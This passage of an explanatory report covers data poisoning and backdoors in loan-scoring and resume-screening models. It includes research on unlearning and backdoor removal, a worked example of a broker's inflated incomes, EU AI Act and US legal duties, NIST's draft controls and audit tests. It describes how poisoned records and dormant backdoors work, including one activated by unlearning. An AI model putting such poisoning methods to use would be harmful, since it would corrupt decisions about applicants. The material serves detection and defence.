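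Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why a repair may fail, which they support with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned records move the weights further than ordinary records do, so a short repair may not move them all the way back. They also move the weights in a direction that training on clean records hardly affects. The researchers found that most repair methods looked successful on a standard privacy test, which checks whether a model still shows signs of having been trained on particular records. A supplier's statement that its model passed such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model has been repaired.

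Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the model's owner had identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Subtract the Corruption*, where they use a small set of similarly corrupted examples to estimate how the corruption changed the weights, then correct for it. This nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy and didn't require the original training data. An employer could try this method on a downloaded model, but would first need a good idea of what the trigger looks like.

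Incomplete detection is a problem for unlearning too. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse rapidly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the bad records. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for this situation, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on. Unlearning can also activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) demonstrated this with planted records that kept a backdoor dormant until unlearning removed their effect.

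After any repair, the lender should rescore the original bad application, try to reproduce the attack, and put the repaired model through the same approval process as any other update.

### A broker's 300 false records

Suppose the lender discovers, after using a model for six months, that a broker inflated the incomes on 300 of the loans in the training table. The loans were real, and their labels, including 80 defaults, all match the payment ledger. The broker may only have wanted commission, but the effect on the model is the same as if the poisoning had been deliberate.

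The false incomes put all 300 loans in a higher-income segment. The borrowers belonged in a lower-income segment, where the other loans default at a rate just below the 15% cut-off. The table shows the number of loans, the number of defaults and the model's decision for each segment.

| Segment | With false incomes | Without the 300 records | With true incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher earners | 200 of 1,300 (15.4%), decline | 120 of 1,000 (12%), approve | 120 of 1,000 (12%), approve |
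| Lower earners | 58 of 400 (14.5%), approve | 58 of 400 (14.5%), approve | 138 of 700 (19.7%), decline |

To find out whom the false records affected, the lender compares two models on past applications:

1. Take all 12,000 applications from the six months of decision logs. Set aside any from this broker until staff have verified the incomes.
2. Score the rest with the preserved model and confirm that the results match the log.
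3. Train a second model without the 300 records, keeping the settings and random numbers the same.
4. Score the same applications with the second model and the same cut-off.
5. List every decision that changes, with refusals that become approvals separate from approvals that become refusals.

Suppose retraining without the broker's records changes 160 decisions. In 120 of them, higher earners who were refused are now approved. The other 40 are scattered among applicants with scores near 15%. Retraining can change borderline decisions whichever records are removed. To measure this effect, the lender can train several more models, each without 300 randomly chosen genuine records. If each of those models also changes about 40 scattered decisions, the broker probably had little to do with the original 40, but the 120 approvals are much harder to explain by chance.

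The lender has also been approving lower earners at a loss, and removing the records doesn't reveal this mistake. If old payslips or bank statements show what the 300 borrowers really earned, the lender can train a third model with the true incomes, and that model declines the lower earners. The correction may overstate lower earners' risk if this broker's clients were less reliable than other people with similar incomes, so the lender should check those clients' results separately.

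Loan officers should offer the 120 declined applicants a new decision based on current information, since their incomes and debts may have changed in the past six months. The lender may also be legally required to notify them. The error would barely have shown in the lender's accounts, because at a 12% default rate it would have earned only about $3,600 from all 120 loans.

Within a year, the lender will see which of the lower earners repay their loans, but it can't see whether the 120 applicants it refused would have repaid. About 14 of them would probably have defaulted, and nobody can find out which. Some may have borrowed elsewhere, and a credit bureau might show how they repaid, but the amount, interest rate and timing would have been different. Others may have gone without a loan. Lending to one of the refused applicants now won't show whether that person would have repaid a loan made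 six months ago. An employer that wrongly rejected a candidate may have already given the job to someone else.

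## What regulators and auditors ask for

From 2 December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require credit scoring and recruitment systems to withstand attacks that include data poisoning and model poisoning. In the United States, lenders and employers must rely on bank supervisors' guidance, discrimination law and a voluntary draft from NIST.

### When the EU rules apply

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists examples that include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. The credit category covers scores for individuals but not fraud detection.

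These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an 8 July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. A system already in use before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The lender's scorer could therefore run for years without having to meet the high-risk rules. Retraining it on newer loans is arguably not a design change, but replacing the base model of a resume screener may well be.

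The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if its provider follows the matching official harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* contains a draft cybersecurity standard that covers both kinds of poisoning. Until a final version is available, a provider has to argue from the wording of the Act that its system complies.

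### Provider or deployer

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Providers have most of the security duties. The lender is both, because it trains and uses its own scorer. An employer that subscribes to a finished resume screener is only a deployer.

The employer in the running example is in a different position because it turns a general text model into a resume screener. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies an outside system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. The employer would then be responsible for weights it did not train.

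Under the amendment, the original provider of a repurposed AI system must give such a company technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that, under draft Commission guidance, makers of multi-purpose systems who want to avoid the high-risk duties themselves would also be expected to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts. The employer should read the terms before it downloads anything, because it can't count on the supplier's help if they rule out recruitment.

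A provider must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies the models and tools inside its system. The amendment exempts free, open-source components but not general-purpose AI models. An employer that builds on an open-weight language model will therefore need an agreement with the developer, even though the download is free. Breaking either duty can lead to a fine, but a developer on another continent seems unlikely to sign agreements with thousands of employers.

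### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning. These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article sets no maximum poisoning rate or minimum score for a backdoor detector, so providers have to justify their own choices.

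A lender would be unwise to leave insiders out of its defences just because "unauthorised third parties" describes an intruder better than a clerk who is allowed to edit labels. The sentence on poisoning isn't limited to a particular kind of attacker, and Article 15 separately requires systems to cope with errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that machine-learning researchers also use "robustness" for unwanted changes in output whether or not an adversary caused them. On that view, the lender needs a way to find the broker's 300 inflated incomes whatever the broker's motive.

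The article also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release produces biased outputs that shape its future inputs. A lender's model that is retrained every three months may not count as such a system, although the lender's wrongful refusals also distort its later training data.

No employer can test a bought model for every possible backdoor. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written about the proposed Act, applies the cybersecurity requirement to the AI system as a whole and treats the model as one component. On that reading, an employer could cite safeguards around the model, such as an independent second model and recruiters who review cases where the two models disagree.

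Checking for poisoning aimed at one ethnic group requires data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The amendment lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, won't work. They must restrict and document access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

### Reporting and record-keeping

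Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as the security company SOCRadar notes. Providers generally must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so poisoning that made a resume screener reject women could qualify, but poisoning that only cost a lender money probably wouldn't. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. Deployers must also tell applicants when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

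The Act requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for investigating an attack. In an earlier example, poisoned models could have been in use for 18 months before the lender noticed. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could not identify most of the people affected.

### US lending and hiring

US bank supervisors have long expected a bank to manage the risk from its models, including those it buys. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and compare predictions with outcomes. The federal banking agencies added in 2023 guidance that a bank remains responsible for work it gives to third parties. Supervisors can replace such guidance without new legislation, so a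 bank should confirm which version is in force before it plans an audit.

Discrimination law can apply even if an outsider caused the harm. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers hiring practices that disproportionately exclude people of one race, sex, religion or national origin, and the applicant doesn't have to prove intent. The employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That would be hard to show for a poisoned screener, because the poison has nothing to do with the job. A screener bought from someone else is still the employer's hiring practice. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination, but an order can't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

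The law on lending is less settled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination, but claims about unintended disparities have relied heavily on its implementing regulation. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that basis for claims, so lenders need to check the regulation's current text.

The same Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The broker's false incomes distorted the lender's model, which led the lender to refuse 120 higher earners and give them reasons drawn from that model. The lender should keep the refusal notices with the rescored decisions so that its lawyers can decide who needs a correction.

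### NIST's draft overlay

NIST gives more technical detail than the AI Act, but in an unfinished document. The document covers overlays, which are selections of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, each adapted to one kind of system. NIST says the overlays are optional.

The August 2025 concept paper proposed four workflows for predictive AI. According to Abaya, writing for the technology company Pellera, they included credit underwriting on a model the organisation runs itself and resume triage with input from the public. NIST's January 2026 outline has only two workflows. It keeps recruitment and adds predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will fail). Credit underwriting no longer has its own worked case, so lenders can still use the controls but must adapt them themselves.

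The outline assigns each control to training, deployment or maintenance, or marks it as continuous. It works through 11 controls as examples, including least privilege (giving each person or program only the access it needs) and baseline configuration (an approved record of how the system should be set up). Among the others:

- **Vulnerability scanning** takes place at deployment, after any significant change to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk.
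- **Quality metrics** can include resilience to known attacks, and a model that misses the organisation's targets should not go live.
- **Real-time monitoring** should recognise attempts at poisoning and evasion and alert the right staff.
- **Exfiltration controls** keep details of the model and training data from leaking, because an attacker could use them to plan a better attack.

Another 48 candidate controls have no guidance yet, including provenance and component authenticity, which matter most to an employer using a downloaded model. NIST also assumes the organisation already has a security programme and the standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. A small lender without these would have much more to do than the outline suggests.

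NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, a quarter that ended in June. But the January outline was still the latest document on the project's page when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS that day, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* says that older documents keep their original wording, so a reviewer may find both names.

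A second NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It can help managers set priorities, but the overlay is more useful for checking one model.

### Whether general security controls are enough

Pillitteri and Vassilev, who presented the overlay project for NIST, expect the controls for AI to be largely the same as those for any software. Their example list for model poisoning contains ordinary measures such as change control, integrity checks, malware protection and supply-chain controls. The January outline fits this view, since five of its 11 worked controls already belong to the moderate-impact set and NIST adds explanation to all 11 without changing any requirements.

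A high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. This mainly helps companies that sell software, since a credit-scoring model that a bank builds for its own use isn't a product on the market.

This approach is practical because requiring a second person to approve label changes works whatever statistical method the lender uses to train its model. Most organisations also have staff who know how to manage access and changes, while few have anyone who can search a neural network for triggers.

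However, some attackers can get past these controls without breaking into anything, such as a broker who inflates incomes or a supplier who signs a backdoored model. The *SAFEAI Full Report*, from the US research organisation MITRE, uses the same NIST catalogue but warns that AI greatly expands the ways to attack a system.

NIST's quality metrics could fill part of this gap, but each organisation chooses its own targets. If the lender had chosen overall accuracy, the model with 100 invented repayments would have passed. General controls are probably enough to stop most tampering by outsiders without access and by staff acting alone. Organisations also need ledger checks, tests by segment and comparisons with an independent model, because these can reveal false information that arrived through a permitted route.

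### Evidence for each stage

A reviewer should ask for records and then test the controls on a copy of the system, so that no test data reaches the real model.

| Stage | Evidence to request | Test to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training, own data | List of everyone who can change labels; signed dataset versions; results of checks against the ledger or hiring records | Ask a clerk to change a label without a second person's approval |
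| Training, outside model | Exact version, publisher's signature, list of base models and datasets, results of isolated testing | Alter one byte of the model file and try to load it |
| Deployment | Log with the original form, column values, model hash, cut-off and score | Pick ten past decisions and have staff reproduce the scores |
| Maintenance | Approval record for each update, with the segments where decisions changed | Add 70 invented repayments to one segment and see who notices |
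| Incident response | Name of the person who can switch the model off; report of the last drill | Announce a drill and time the switch to human review |

### Telling a working control from a document

Some compliance checklists are easy to pass with paperwork. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and completed robustness tests. These questions help find missing records, but a lender could truthfully answer yes if it had tested its model against random errors, which have little effect on any particular segment of applicants, and never against targeted poisoning.

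Planting false records gives stronger evidence. Suppose the reviewer changes 30 labels in a copy of the loan table and the ledger check finds all 30. A check that misses 10% of false labels would have only about a 4% chance of doing this (0.9 to the power of 30). The reviewer should choose the loans without telling the staff who run the check. The result applies only to false labels, so inflated incomes need a separate test against payslips or bank statements.

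Working controls produce some false alarms, which should appear in their logs. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of good records should flag about 20 loans in each monthly batch of 2,000, even if nobody is attacking. If there are no flags in its log for six months, the filter probably isn't running or its threshold is too high to be useful. If there are 20 flags a month but each is closed within a minute, staff are probably approving the records without looking at them.

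Dates also show whether a control was applied in time. If an approval was signed after the model went live, or a dataset was signed after training finished, the signature came too late to keep out a bad model or poisoned data. The reviewer can compare these dates with the server's own records, which are harder to alter before an audit than a policy document.
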